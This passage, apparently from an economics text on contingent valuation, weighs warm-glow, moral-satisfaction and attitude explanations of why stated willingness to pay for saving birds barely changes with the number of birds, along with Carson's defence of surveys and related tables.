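The same correlations raise a more serious problem for the moral satisfaction hypothesis. Average political support for an intervention predicted the order of payments exactly as well as average satisfaction did, at 0.84, and the rated importance of the problem did nearly as well, at 0.76. Payment correlates with practically every sign that people care about an issue. We would therefore expect the correlation that Kahneman and Knetsch found in 1992 whether people were buying moral satisfaction or were simply more willing to pay for things they thought mattered.

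### When the feeling is free

Kahneman and Knetsch described a purchase in which a person gives up money in exchange for a feeling. In a 1993 chapter of the Exxon conference volume, Diamond and Hausman added that a survey contribution is hypothetical, so respondents can get a warm glow from "an unlimited number of large answers". Bishop calls this the good feelings hypothesis.

An answer of $80 means different things under the two versions. If the respondent is buying the feeling, $80 is what the feeling is worth to them, and they would really pay it, but it is not the price of the birds. If the feeling is free, the respondent might not pay anything, and the $80 is not a price at all, so the free version does more damage to the method.

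Bishop's main objection to this claim comes from the Vancouver survey. The first group offered $136 for environmental services and then put only $29 of that towards disaster preparedness. He asks why people who could feel good without paying didn't name a larger sum at the second question and feel even better.

The Vancouver survey may not be the best way to answer this question. The first group was dividing a sum it had already named, so allocating more of the $136 to disasters would have left less for wildlife or parks without increasing the total gift. Respondents who wanted to feel good for free had already got all the satisfaction available by naming the total.

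Surveys that ask for a new sum each time are a better test, and Niewijk describes one. Chicago residents said they would pay an average of $90 for clearer views in the Grand Canyon. The next year, researchers asked Chicago residents the same question, but only after asking what they would pay for clearer air in Chicago and in the eastern United States. The average for the Grand Canyon fell to $16. If people could enjoy giving any number of large answers at no cost, it should have stayed near $90.

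A defender of the free version could reply that people want only a limited amount of good feeling, and that one or two generous answers provide it. The later answers should then be undistorted, and Bishop asks whether they are valid measures of willingness to pay. If they are, the correct value for rescue equipment is the first group's $14, and surveys can measure value provided that they ask about something else first. That conflicts with Kahneman and Knetsch's conclusion that the answers do not reflect the economic value of the goods. If the later answers are not valid either, something other than good feelings must be wrong with them. Bishop complains that the hypothesis lacks a theory that would settle the matter, so its supporters can fit it to almost any sequence of answers.

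## Warm glow as a real benefit to the giver

Andreoni's warm glow, unlike the idea of free good feelings, has a worked-out theory behind it. He developed it to explain charitable giving, not survey answers, in response to a prediction about government spending that did not fit the facts.

Economists had assumed that people give to a charity only because they want its work done. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town each give $100 a year to a homeless shelter, and care only about the shelter's budget and what they have left to spend on themselves. The town then taxes each resident $40 and gives the money to the shelter. If everyone cuts their gift to $60, the shelter still receives $100,000 and each resident still contributes $100 in total. Residents chose this outcome before the tax, so they will choose it again, and the shelter's budget will not change. Economists call this result neutrality,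 or complete crowding out of private gifts by public money. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) derive the same result when the government also subsidises gifts. Public spending adds to the total only once it is large enough to drive private gifts to zero.

Real donors respond much less to public spending than the theory predicts. The theory also had trouble explaining why so many people give to charities such as the American Red Cross. Andreoni showed in 1988 that if people care only about the total, the share of them who give anything shrinks to zero as the economy grows.

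Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, changed one assumption. He supposed that people also get something from the act of giving, and wrote their wellbeing as

U(x, G, g)

where x is what the person spends on themselves, G is the total that everyone contributes to the cause, and g is the person's own gift. The gift counts twice, once as part of the total and once in its own right. A dollar of tax and a dollar of voluntary giving do the same for the shelter, but only the second provides the glow. A resident who cut their gift from $100 to $60 would lose some of it, so they might cut it only to $85. If everyone did the same, the shelter would end up with $125,000.

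The same assumption changes other predictions. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) predicts that moving income from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total given, whereas the older theory predicts no change.

Andreoni's model has three kinds of giver. A pure altruist cares about their own consumption (x) and the total amount of the public good (G), and does not mind who pays for it. A pure egoist cares about x and the size of their own gift (g), and would be just as happy to give if the gift achieved nothing. An impure altruist cares about all three. These are technical labels, so a pure egoist may still be a very generous donor.

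### What each would pay for a larger project

The model's prediction about scale follows from the definition of willingness to pay as the sum that leaves a person exactly as well off as before. If paying also provides a glow, that sum W satisfies

u(M − W, G₁, W) = u(M, G₀, 0)

where M is income and the project raises the total from G₀ to G₁. The payment now appears on the left twice, because it reduces what the person can spend and also counts as a gift. If we measure everything in dollars, and ignore the effect of being slightly poorer, this becomes

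W = A + H(W)

where A is what the improvement itself is worth to the person and H(W) is what it is worth to them to have given W. For a pure altruist H is zero, so W = A. For a pure egoist A is zero, so W = H(W), and the size of the project doesn't appear in the equation at all.

Suppose one project saves 2,000 birds and another saves 20,000. Anyone who cares about the birds values the smaller project at $6 and the larger one at $24. The warm glow from giving W dollars is worth 5√W dollars to anyone who enjoys giving, so each extra dollar adds less glow than the one before.

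| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | $6 | $24 | 0.60 |
| Impure altruist | $36 | $64 | 0.25 |
| Pure egoist | $25 | $25 | 0 |

The egoist stops at $25 because a gift of $25 is worth exactly $25 to them, and a larger one is worth less than it costs. The impure altruist pays $36 for the smaller project, $6 for the birds and $30 for the glow. For the larger project, this person's percentage increase lies between the other two, but their dollar increase is the largest, at $28 against the altruist's $18, because the higher payment brings more glow. So an impure altruist can look insensitive to scale when the increase is measured as a percentage, while adding more money than someone who cares only about the birds.

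An altruist will also offer the same amount for a larger project if the smaller one is already enough for them. Someone who wants a healthy duck population, and thinks that saving 2,000 birds secures it, has no reason to pay more to save 20,000. According to Bishop, *A note on the warm glow of giving and scope sensitivity* (Chilton and Hutchinson, 2000) was the first paper to show that pure egoists should pay the same for both sizes. He concludes that a flat response from such people is not a failed scope test. They have answered correctly and would really pay the sum they named.

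For warm glow to explain the bird survey, egoists would have to be very common. The average offer rose only from $80 to $88 when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Suppose all the money came from pure egoists and pure altruists, and the altruists' offers only doubled. Then the altruists could have supplied only $8 of the first $80, and the egoists the other $72. Sampling error allows for a somewhat larger altruistic share, but not a large one unless the altruists were already close to satisfied. Bishop therefore thinks warm glow causes flat answers only in extreme circumstances.

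He also argues that the theory doesn't predict the other half of the embedding effect, in which the same rescue equipment drew $123 on its own and $14 at the end of a list. This argument is weaker, because his model has only one cause and one payment. If the glow depends on everything a person gives, the egoist in the table would offer nothing for the birds after promising $25 to another cause. That is close to what Kahneman and Knetsch had in mind, and it follows from Andreoni's kind of reasoning once there are two causes.

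### Glow that depends on the good done

The egoist's gift stays flat as the benefit grows because the model assumes that the glow depends only on the size of the gift. *I Don't Want to Hear About it* (Nyborg 2008) compares this assumption with alternatives, using the example of a healthy person who can pay for cleaner air that benefits only people with asthma. In the standard warm-glow model, that person gives until the glow from giving another dollar is worth no more to them than spending it on themselves. The gift doesn't depend on how many people have asthma or how effectively the money cleans the air.

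In a second version, which Nyborg calls consequentialist warm glow, people feel better about a gift the more good they believe it does. In a third, people feel uncomfortable if they give less than they think they ought to, and the amount they ought to give rises with the good it would do. Both kinds of giver pay more when they believe more people will benefit.

Someone with a consequentialist glow who expects little good from a gift will look for easily available information about it, because that might make giving more rewarding. Someone moved by duty may pay not to find out, since learning more might increase the obligation. Nyborg cites an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which most people chose to split money evenly, $5 each, rather than take $6 and leave the other person $1. When the other person's payoff was hidden but people could reveal it for free by pressing a button, only about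 half did, and choices became more selfish.

The shoppers in Georgia had no such choice, because each form stated a number of birds. If their warm glow or sense of duty had depended on how much good their money would do, the groups told about more birds should have offered more, unless the percentages convinced them that all three numbers were trivial. Warm glow can therefore explain the flat payments most easily in its simplest form, in which people pay for the satisfaction of giving, whatever the result.

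### Separating the outcome from the giving

A survey that records only payments cannot distinguish an egoist from an altruist who is already satisfied. Bishop describes two thought experiments, based on donations to protect grizzly bears, that would tell them apart.

Suppose Ruth would give $30 to a grizzly fund. In the first thought experiment, the fund cannot accept her gift, but a stranger who had not planned to donate gives $30 instead. The bears benefit just as much, and Ruth has given nothing. What this is worth to her, say $4, is the value she places on the outcome.

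In the second experiment Ruth gives her $30, but another donor who had planned to give $30 keeps it, so the bears are no better off than if she had given nothing. If giving is still worth something to her, that value must come from the act itself. If the act is worth $33 to her, adding the $4 she places on the outcome gives $37, so the $30 gift leaves her better off. Without the warm glow she would keep her money, because the outcome alone is worth much less to her than $30.

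Ruth is an impure altruist. She would be a pure altruist if the second value were zero and a pure egoist if the first were zero. The small first value is realistic, because a $30 gift does little for any bear, and anyone who gives it to a large fund is probably getting something else from it. But $4 is only what Ruth would pay for the protection that $30 buys, so we can infer little from it about what she would pay for a national programme that doubled the number of bears. Donations and votes on public programmes therefore measure different things, even when the cause is the same.

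### Taxes and higher prices

Andreoni's model concerns voluntary gifts. Most modern surveys describe the payment as a tax, and the bird survey described it as higher prices. Neither is a gift, because taxpayers and drivers have to pay whether or not they value the benefit.

Bishop extends the model to taxes by allowing people to feel better or worse for paying a tax towards a public good. The only study he knew of, a laboratory experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), found no evidence of a warm glow from paying taxes, positive or negative. One experiment can easily miss a small effect, and people may feel differently about a tax in a laboratory than about their own tax bill. Bishop suspects that the real effect is negative, because people dislike taxes. If he is right, surveys that use a tax as the form of payment will tend to understate what a good is worth.

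As a more neutral alternative he suggests a change in prices. The bird survey used this payment vehicle, so warm glow is an awkward explanation of its results. People may well get a glow from choosing to pay extra for eco-labelled goods, but it is much less obvious that they would feel generous about a higher petrol price that everybody had to pay.

The glow could instead have come from filling in the form, but that is the free version of moral satisfaction, and not Andreoni's.

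### Whether the glow belongs in the total

The NOAA panel (Arrow and colleagues) instructed survey designers to "deflect the general 'warm-glow' of giving", a guideline that Bishop quotes and rejects. The panel feared that respondents might be expressing public spirit instead of their willingness to pay for the programme in question. It thought that detailed information, including about substitutes, would help deflect the warm glow.

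Bishop argues that the definition of willingness to pay leaves out motives, and he cites the principle, from Carson and two co-authors, that where there is utility there is value. He also cites Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997), *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods*, and the work of Chilton and Hutchinson as agreeing that warm glow should count.

Champ and colleagues collected real contributions towards an unfamiliar environmental good that people valued mostly for nonuse reasons. They argued that the sums were a "theoretical lower bound" on its value. This makes sense if the main problem with donations is that people hold back and let others pay. But Chilton and Hutchinson (1999) extended their model and found that, with warm glow, the value of a good depends on whether private donors or the government provides it. Ruth, for example, gives $30, but the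 same extra protection would be worth only $4 to her if the government provided it without her gift. Her donation is therefore not a lower bound on what government provision is worth to her.

In a different setting, Diamond (2006) argues against counting warm glow in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*. He asks whether society gains if the government stops paying for a public good and donors pay for exactly the same amount of it. He accepts that there is a clear argument for saying yes, because preferences that include warm glow determine how people behave.

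His first objection is a practical one. People also get satisfaction from voting and from campaigning for public programmes, so an analysis that counts only the pleasure of donating will favour charity over government for no good reason. The glow also depends heavily on context. Donors might lose much of it if they realised that the government had arranged for them to be asked. Some of what looks like pleasure is relief from social pressure to give, and the government could make people better off by reducing that pressure. Counting the glow would also justify spending money to produce it, and he writes that "somehow this does not seem like a good use of resources."

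Diamond adds an argument the economist Peter Hammond had made about altruism. A measure of social welfare already includes other people's benefits from a public good, so adding the donor's pleasure in those benefits counts them twice. This is persuasive for a hospital, where the patients' gains are already counted. It is weaker for ducks in Oklahoma, because cost-benefit analysis doesn't count the ducks' own gains, only human concern for them.

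Nyborg leaves the benefits of a good self-image out of her measure of social welfare, mainly to keep the algebra simple. She mentions the argument that the satisfaction of doing good should not be part of the definition of "good", but finds it hard to claim that this satisfaction is less real than other benefits.

### When nobody makes the gift

The choice matters most when analysts multiply an answer by the number of households. Arrow and colleagues noted that average answers of $20 to $50 were common, and that with 100 million American households even modest answers often implied totals of more than $1 billion. They did not think such totals were absurd in themselves, because it is hard to have any intuition about the right total.

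Suppose, though, that covering the oil ponds would cost $1 billion, and that the average household values the birds at $2 and the act of giving at $20. A survey that asks for donations would produce a figure of $22 per household, or $2.2 billion across 100 million households, which is more than twice the cost. If oil companies or the general budget then pay for the nets, no household gives anything, so none gets the $20 of satisfaction it would have had from giving. The benefit is then only $200 million, a fifth of the cost.

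Even if the campaign went ahead, households could probably have got much the same glow by giving to a food bank. Counting all of the glow as a benefit of the nets assumes the money would otherwise have given them none.

If people pay about the same for any number of birds, an agency can raise the measured benefit by splitting one project into many. In the bird survey, one programme to save 200,000 birds would be worth $88 to the average household. Saving the same number through a hundred separate programmes of 2,000 birds each would be worth $80 per programme, or $8,000 a year in total. People would tire of giving long before the hundredth programme, but separate surveys would not show this because each would cover only one programme. Arrow and colleagues shared this concern, doubting that the average household would pay $50, or even $5, to prevent every kind of environmental damage.

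Bishop's answer to much of this is that the survey should describe the way people would actually pay, so that it measures whatever glow they would feel. A programme funded by taxes needs a question about taxes, and the glow will then be small if the laboratory result holds. Applied strictly, his rule would exclude most of the glow that worried the panel, although he counts glow as a benefit in principle and the panel did not.

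The rule is harder to apply to damage claims, where the dispute began. After an oil spill the polluter pays, so the survey has to ask about a household payment that nobody intends to collect, and no payment vehicle can match how people would really pay. Any pleasure respondents would take in that payment ends up in the claim, although the panel thought a polluter should not have to cover this self-approval.

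## Dollar answers as expressions of attitude

In both Andreoni's model and the 1992 claim about moral satisfaction, a person trades money for a feeling. Kahneman moved away from this idea in later work with Ilana Ritov and David Schkade. On the later view, someone who offers $80 to help the birds is reporting how strongly they feel about the birds, in dollars because the survey asked for dollars, and may not be buying anything.

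Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, illustrate this with a question about how much people would contribute to prevent starvation in Africa this year. Economists assume a purchase model, in which respondents work out the most their household would pay to end the famine completely instead of having only the relief now expected. Kahneman and Ritov find this far-fetched. They propose a contribution model, in which respondents assume that some relief will arrive, that it will fall short, and that their own money will be a tiny part of the total. The sum they name shows how much they favour famine relief. Someone who offers the same amount for Ethiopia as for all of Africa may simply feel equally favourable towards each cause when considering it alone, and need not think that helping the rest of Africa is worthless.

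In 1994 Kahneman and Ritov still allowed that a contribution could be viewed as a purchase of moral satisfaction. By 1999 Kahneman and colleagues had made attitudes central to their account. They define an attitude as a tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably, which people can express by smiling, voting, giving to charity or answering a survey. The satisfaction someone expects from giving is another expression of the attitude. If so, the argument over whether respondents tell the truth or deliberately exaggerate is a distraction, as Spash (2000) points out in *Ethical Motives and Charitable Contributions in Contingent Valuation*.

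Kahneman and colleagues compare the dollar question to a laboratory task in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones. Listeners agree fairly well about ratios, such as which tone is twice as loud as another. But one listener may use numbers ten times as high as another's unless the experimenter assigns a number to a standard tone. Surveys provide no such standard, so a person who offers $10 for birds and $20 for whales may feel much the same as one who offers $100 and $200. Kahneman and colleagues note that the size of people's offers usually has little or no relation to their income or environmental involvement, although in the bird survey, hunters and people troubled by any bird's death tended to offer more.

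The sums people name are also easy to shift. In one study, researchers asked museum visitors whether they would pay more or less than a stated amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year, then asked for the most they would pay. The average answer was $20 when the stated amount was $5 and $143 when it was $400.

### The headline study

In the summer of 1991, Kahneman and Ritov collected judgements of 37 public issues from 1,441 museum visitors, with a grant from the oil company Chevron. Visitors read short statements in the style of newspaper headlines, most followed by a one-sentence remedy. One headline reported that pollution threatened the peregrine falcon, and the remedy was a special programme to protect it. The issues ranged from endangered ferrets and decaying lighthouses to lead poisoning and AIDS in Africa.

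Each visitor judged 9 to 19 issues on just one of four scales:

- the voluntary contribution they would make through their tax form
- their support for government action that would cost public money, from 0 to 4
- the personal satisfaction they would expect from contributing, from 0 to 4
- the importance of the problem, from 0 to 6

Kahneman and Ritov ranked the issues by the average answer on each scale and measured how closely the rankings agreed. People who rated importance were not shown a remedy, and the satisfaction question covered only 19 of the issues.

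| | Payment | Support | Importance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.87 | | | |
| Support | 0.84 | 0.85 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The figures on the diagonal show how closely a ranking matches itself when researchers repeatedly resample the same answers. The ranking by payment matched the ranking by political support (0.84) almost as closely as it matched a resampled version of itself (0.87).

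Payments did not separate big problems from small ones well. With answers above $100 counted as $100, the averages ranged from $2.24 for replanting Spanish moss, a grey plant that hangs from trees, to $23.96 for saving the South American rain forest. Kahneman and Ritov thought this ratio of about ten to one was far too small for such different causes. Differences between issues accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in payments, compared with 16 per cent of the variation in importance ratings.

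Some answers also broke the rule that a larger good should be worth at least as much as part of it. Different groups read about a rise in multiple myeloma, a bone-marrow cancer, and the remedy was always more research on the disease. People offered an average of $12.80 when the headline mentioned no age group, $8.55 when it reported a rise among the elderly, and $17.35 when it reported a rise among young people. People can easily feel more strongly about young cancer patients than about cancer patients in general. But respondents might also have taken a rise among the young as a sign of a more worrying cause, so the higher figure may not reflect feeling alone.

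People also sometimes offered more when humans had caused the problem. They offered about $6 for Mediterranean dolphins threatened by a virus and $19 for dolphins threatened by pollution, but the two other pairs of headlines that varied the cause showed little difference. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), an earlier study of 16 issues, also found a significant but modest increase when humans had caused the harm.

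### Moral satisfaction as one symptom

Expected satisfaction predicted willingness to pay no better than support for government action did, which weakens the 1992 evidence for moral satisfaction. Satisfaction also correlated with support and importance about as strongly as it did with willingness to pay.

Kahneman and colleagues write any answer X as the sum of three parts:

X = A + S + e

where A is the underlying feeling about the issue, S is whatever is specific to the question, and e is error. Most of the variation comes from A. Someone who cares about elephants will rate ivory poaching as important, support action against it, expect satisfaction from helping and offer more money. Satisfaction and payment then rise together because both depend on A, in the way that a fever and a cough can come from the same infection. Satisfaction might still motivate some of the payments, but these correlations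 can't single it out as the cause.

A study of punitive damages, the extra sums that juries award to punish a defendant, shows the same pattern. Kahneman, Schkade and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave 899 people eligible for jury service short accounts of 28 cases in which a product had injured someone. Separate groups rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, rated how severely to punish it, or set an award in dollars. The ranking of cases by dollar award correlated 0.80 with the ranking by outrage and 0.92 with the ranking by punishment. Dollar answers can therefore behave like ratings of a feeling even when the people giving them neither buy nor pay for anything, but that doesn't prove that respondents to willingness-to-pay surveys are doing the same thing.

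An economist could accept all these correlations, because people with ordinary economic preferences would also offer more for problems they considered important. The rankings show that dollar answers and ratings have a common source, but not whether that source is a feeling or an economic preference.

Spash objects that studies of this kind, including Kahneman's, describe the choice in too little detail to represent contingent valuation. Kahneman and Ritov had anticipated this objection. They argued that errors in quick judgements usually persist, in a milder form, in careful ones, so defenders of surveys should have to show that their methods avoid these errors. They judged the method "not proven", a verdict from Scottish law.

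John Payne, Schkade and two colleagues later ran a fairer test, in which 190 people answered five surveys of realistic length on subjects such as wolves, salmon and oil spills. Each person gave both payments and ratings, in sessions two weeks apart. The rankings again agreed closely, with correlations between 0.67 and 1. The typical correlation between one person's payments and their ratings was 0.51, which partly addresses Nickerson's objection to drawing conclusions about individuals from averages. However, none of the ratings concerned moral satisfaction, so the study supports the attitude account more than the 1992 claim.

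The headline study also asked for voluntary contributions, which may have encouraged people to think like donors. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Guagnano, Dietz and Stern, 1994) tested whether the form of payment matters. In telephone interviews with 367 people in Virginia, a psychological model of altruism explained what they would pay, except when the payment was a tax. But Spash found that the questions also differed in other ways, because those about a fund asked what people would contribute once and those about a tax asked what increase would be "reasonable". The comparison therefore can't show that a tax makes people think like buyers.

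The evidence on individual motives is more mixed. *Testing Kahneman's Attitudinal WTP Hypothesis* (Ryan and Spash, 2010) found that some positive offers reflected a wish to contribute, while others reflected economic motives. Whether people offered anything at all did not seem to depend on attitudes alone. *Is WTP an attitudinal measure?* (2011) adds that offers cluster on the denominations of banknotes and coins, which suggests that people differ in how they use a money scale. If respondents differ in these ways, no single account will fully explain the average offer.

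### One oil-soaked bird

Attitudes alone don't explain why the number of birds makes so little difference, since people could have stronger attitudes towards larger losses. Kahneman and colleagues therefore add a second idea, valuation by prototype, in which people judge a whole set by one typical member. Applied to the bird survey, it works like this:

1. The respondent reads that birds are drowning in oil ponds, along with a figure such as 20,000.
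2. The description calls up an image, perhaps of one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, unable to escape.
3. The image evokes a feeling of a certain strength.
4. The respondent turns that feeling into a sum of money.

Respondents picture the same bird whether 2,000 or 200,000 have died, so the number can affect their answer only if they go back to it. Kahneman and colleagues call the result extension neglect, where extension means the size of the set.

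They offer the image as a probable explanation, but nobody asked the shoppers in Georgia what they had pictured. When Schkade and Payne had people think aloud while answering the same questionnaire, many mentioned their usual donations or their share of the cost, or said they were guessing. An image could still have influenced how strongly people felt without their mentioning it, so this evidence neither confirms nor refutes the explanation.

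The main support comes from other judgements in which people neglect size, such as how they weigh statistical evidence. A coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 looks more biased than one that lands heads 550 times in 1,000, but a fair coin is far less likely to produce the second result. People compare the proportion of heads with what they expect from a fair coin and give too little weight to the number of tosses.

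Pain is another example. In studies, people held a hand in cold water, listened to loud noise or underwent painful medical procedures, reporting their discomfort from moment to moment and then judging the whole episode. The episode's length had little effect on the overall judgement. People seem to judge an episode by a moment they consider typical, and how the episode ends strongly affects which moment that is. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can therefore make the episode seem less bad, even though it increases the total pain.

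These parallels support the idea of a general habit of judgement because they occur in tasks with no donation, tax or question about the environment. Such a habit would explain all of them, whereas moral satisfaction can't explain why people overlook the number of coin tosses. Still, it may not be the reason willingness to pay barely rises with the size of the benefit.

### When people notice the number

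Kahneman and colleagues found that size does affect judgements when it is both noticeable and easy to interpret as large or small. A death rate of 0.0004 per cent looks low because of all the zeros. The difference between 20,000 and 200,000 birds has much less effect on someone who sees only one of the figures. Size does matter in experiments that show each person several sizes in turn, because they draw attention to size and give people a standard for judging it.

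Kahneman and Ritov told people that a species had declined, for example that the number of dolphins in a coastal preserve had fallen by 50 per cent. They varied the size of the fall and the species, from the well loved to the unappealing. Some people rated the importance of the problem. Others imagined a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund and said how much of it they would divert to restoring that species. Oddly, on both measures a larger fall raised the answers by almost the same amount for every species.

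Suppose, with invented figures, that people divert $14 to dolphins and $4 to a species of snail after a small fall in numbers. If a larger fall raises the dolphin figure by $3 to $17, the additive pattern implies that the snail figure also rises by $3, to $7. If people instead multiplied the value of each animal by the number lost, a fall that doubled the snail figure to $8 would also double the dolphin figure to $28. The additive pattern is hard to defend because it makes saving additional dolphins worth no more than saving additional snails, even though people care much more about dolphins.

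People expressing an attitude seem to treat size as one more feature of the situation. Kahneman and colleagues imagine someone thinking that a medical procedure is quite painful but at least short. Willingness to pay can therefore rise with the size of a benefit, and a survey can pass a scope test, even if people do not use size the way economic theory requires.

### Judging options side by side

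Seeing several options together, known as joint evaluation, can change how much people value each one. Researchers have since tested language models for the same effect.

Kahneman and colleagues showed the effect with two problems: damage to coral reefs from cyanide fishing in Asia and a rise in multiple myeloma among the elderly. People judged one problem, then saw the other and considered both before answering. In one study, 100 museum visitors rated importance from 0 to 6, and in another, 261 residents of Austin, Texas, said what they would pay.

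| | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of coral reefs | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Importance of myeloma | 3.24 | 4.26 |
| Payment for coral reefs | $45 | $59 |
| Payment for myeloma | $69 | $109 |

The paper's explanation is that people compare a problem with others of its own kind. Damage to reefs seems serious among ecological problems, while myeloma, a cancer that mostly affects the old, seems fairly minor among threats to health. People consider that one problem concerns human health and the other doesn't only when they see the two together, and the order of the importance ratings then reverses. People were already willing to pay more for myeloma when they saw each problem separately, and the gap grew from $24 to $50 when they saw both.

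The change in dollars is the more telling result because a dollar is worth the same for reefs and cancer, while "important" can mean important for an ecological problem, just as a big eagle is only big for a bird. The authors therefore infer that the comparison changed the feeling itself, not just the words people used for it.

Direct choices show a similar effect. When some visitors in the headline study chose between free medical checks for farm workers at risk of skin cancer and protected breeding areas for Australian mammals, 72 chose the checks and 31 chose the breeding areas. Among the people who named payments for both, 33 offered more for the checks, 36 more for the mammals and 43 the same for each. Across seven such pairs, 66 per cent of choices favoured human health, but only 41 per cent of those who named unequal payments offered more for it. The mismatch did not appear when both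 problems were of the same kind. Kahneman and Ritov conclude that, if choices are the better guide, payment questions overstate the value of things people will never use or see. Surveys after an oil spill are meant to measure this value.

The coral-reef comparison varies the kind of problem, so it provides little direct evidence about quantity. But it supports Boyle's objection that each shopper in the bird survey saw only one number. Showing shoppers all three numbers would have given them a standard for comparison. That standard would have depended on which numbers the researcher chose, since 200,000 deaths look enormous next to 2,000 but small next to 10 million.

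### Is insensitivity inevitable?

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that inadequate sensitivity to scope is "inevitable" in surveys that vary the quantity of a single good. They write that it is naive to expect "minor methodological adjustments" to overcome broad psychological laws. But they state that extension neglect is "neither universal nor absolute".

The two statements are compatible, because "inadequate" does not mean "absent". The authors accept that payments sometimes rise, but doubt that they will ever reliably satisfy the adding-up test. This test requires the payment for a package to equal the payment for one part plus the payment for the rest once that part is already provided. A survey can therefore find a significant rise with scope without refuting them. Their claim is also much weaker than a prediction that answers will be flat, so it can't explain a flat result without some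 further reason why people ignored the number in that survey.

By their own account, people neglect size when nothing draws attention to it and the number is hard to interpret. Better survey design can address both problems. The bird survey did help people interpret its numbers by giving them as percentages of the population, but all three percentages sound small. So even on this account, the flat answers don't necessarily show that people ignored the size of the loss.

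The Wisconsin study by Heberlein and colleagues is a useful check because it measured attitudes as well as payments. Homeowners in the north of the state offered an average of $107 to protect water quality in one chain of lakes and $260 for all the lakes in two counties. They also thought more about the larger group of lakes and rated its water more highly. Offers for wolves averaged $42 for a population of 300 and $40 for 800, and people were more satisfied with 300. One person who offered $500 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800 worried that the larger number would turn the public against them.

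These results support the link between payments and attitudes but count against the idea that attitudes must be insensitive to scope. People can feel more strongly about a larger good, or have a sensible reason to prefer a smaller one. The lakes are not a strict counterexample, because they differ from one another and many respondents used them. The questionnaire also explained the smaller and larger areas before respondents named a sum, and Kahneman and colleagues expect such prompts to make answers more sensitive to scope. A rise from $107 to $260 also doesn't show that the answers would add up. Kahneman and colleagues likewise reject a survey about Los Angeles harbour as evidence of sensitivity to scope, because its larger programme added better-loved species.

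The evidence supports a strong tendency to neglect quantity when people judge one unfamiliar figure on its own, but it doesn't establish that every survey must fail. All of it comes from hypothetical questions, which the researchers acknowledge are favourable to their account.

Kahneman and colleagues would still use public attitudes in policy, but not people's dollar answers. They propose that experts and politicians should agree on dollar values for a few hypothetical cases of environmental damage. After a real spill, a survey would ask people how serious it is compared with those cases, and its place among them would determine its dollar value. Kahneman and colleagues want experts involved partly because they think experts are more likely to consider how large the damage is and how long it lasts.

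## The defence of surveys

Kahneman and colleagues thought that inadequate sensitivity to scope was inevitable. Defenders of contingent valuation accept that a hurried survey on an unfamiliar subject can easily produce answers that barely change with the size of the benefit, but deny that a careful survey must do so. Carson set out this case in 1997, and also argued that people can have ordinary economic reasons for not paying more for more. If weak surveys are the cause, better ones should make payments rise with the size of the benefit, whereas if people value the extra amount at very little, payments should stay flat however good the survey is.

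### Counting the studies

Carson searched for studies that, like the bird survey, had asked separate random groups about different amounts of a good. Diamond and Hausman had said they knew of no such tests beyond Kahneman's and those that Exxon sponsored. Carson listed about 30 in which willingness to pay differed significantly with the amount on offer, and counted 19 that concerned goods people value largely without using them. Most of the studies were designed to compare versions of a real project, not to test the survey method. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000) later counted 31 studies that found a response to scope and four that did not.

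According to Carson, the surveys that failed tended to have small samples or poorly designed questionnaires. Some made the larger project seem less likely to succeed. Others relied on telephone calls or people recruited in shopping malls, who had little reason to concentrate. Carson, Flores and Meade point out that a reader can check for vaguely described goods, implausible payments and hasty interviews before looking at any results. Without such checks, blaming weak surveys could easily become circular, with defenders calling a survey weak because its answers barely rose with the size of the benefit.

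A few researchers have improved surveys that had failed to show a response to size. Douglas Krieger asked people what they would pay for complete and partial programmes to inform anglers about toxic chemicals in fish. In the pilot study, people offered similar amounts for both. After Krieger rewrote the questionnaire more clearly, the amounts differed. This suggests that poor wording can hide a response to size. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also rewrote surveys that had already shown a response, because a second attempt will sometimes succeed by chance.

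Carson also cites much older research on the wording of opinion polls. In a 1951 experiment, 82 per cent of people agreed that something "should" be done to make medical bills easier to pay, but only 63 per cent agreed that something "might" be done. Carson infers that people who notice a single word are unlikely to overlook the size of an environmental project. The comparison is not quite fair, because everyone knows the difference between "should" and "might", whereas on the attitude account people overlook the figure of 20,000 birds because they have nothing to compare it with.

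The count of 31 to four is also less lopsided than it looks. Carson counted a study as a success if it contained a difference significant at the lenient 10 per cent level. Several studies therefore qualified even though people offered no more for the largest programme than for a smaller one. The list also includes studies of hospital waiting times and hunting trips, which people know from experience.

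When Heberlein and colleagues adapted Carson's list to environmental studies, they counted 16 that passed, four that failed and two with mixed results. They asked what would become of the theory of gravity if one rock in five landed on the ceiling. The failure rate may be higher for nonuse values. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues in which 27 of 59 studies of nonuse values failed a scope test that compared separate groups. Carson's review refutes the claim that flat answers are universal, but flat answers are common for goods with nonuse value, the kind that started the dispute.

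### A second look at Exxon's data

The counts differ partly because Carson moved two of the Exxon studies from the failures to the successes after analysing their data again.

Diamond, Hausman and two colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to protect one of three wilderness areas, of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They used a test that ignores the order of the sizes and found no significant difference between the groups' payments. Carson and Nicholas Flores fitted a line relating payment to acreage, which uses the order, and found a significant upward slope. People also offered an average of $29 for one large area and $79 for all 57 areas, which had about ten times as much land.

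The other study was the one in which Schkade and Payne had people think aloud while answering the bird questionnaire. Their results look rather different from those in Georgia:

| | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Median payment | $25 | $30 | $50 |
| Mean payment | $84 | $62 | $122 |
| Mean without the two largest answers | $54 | $62 | $88 |

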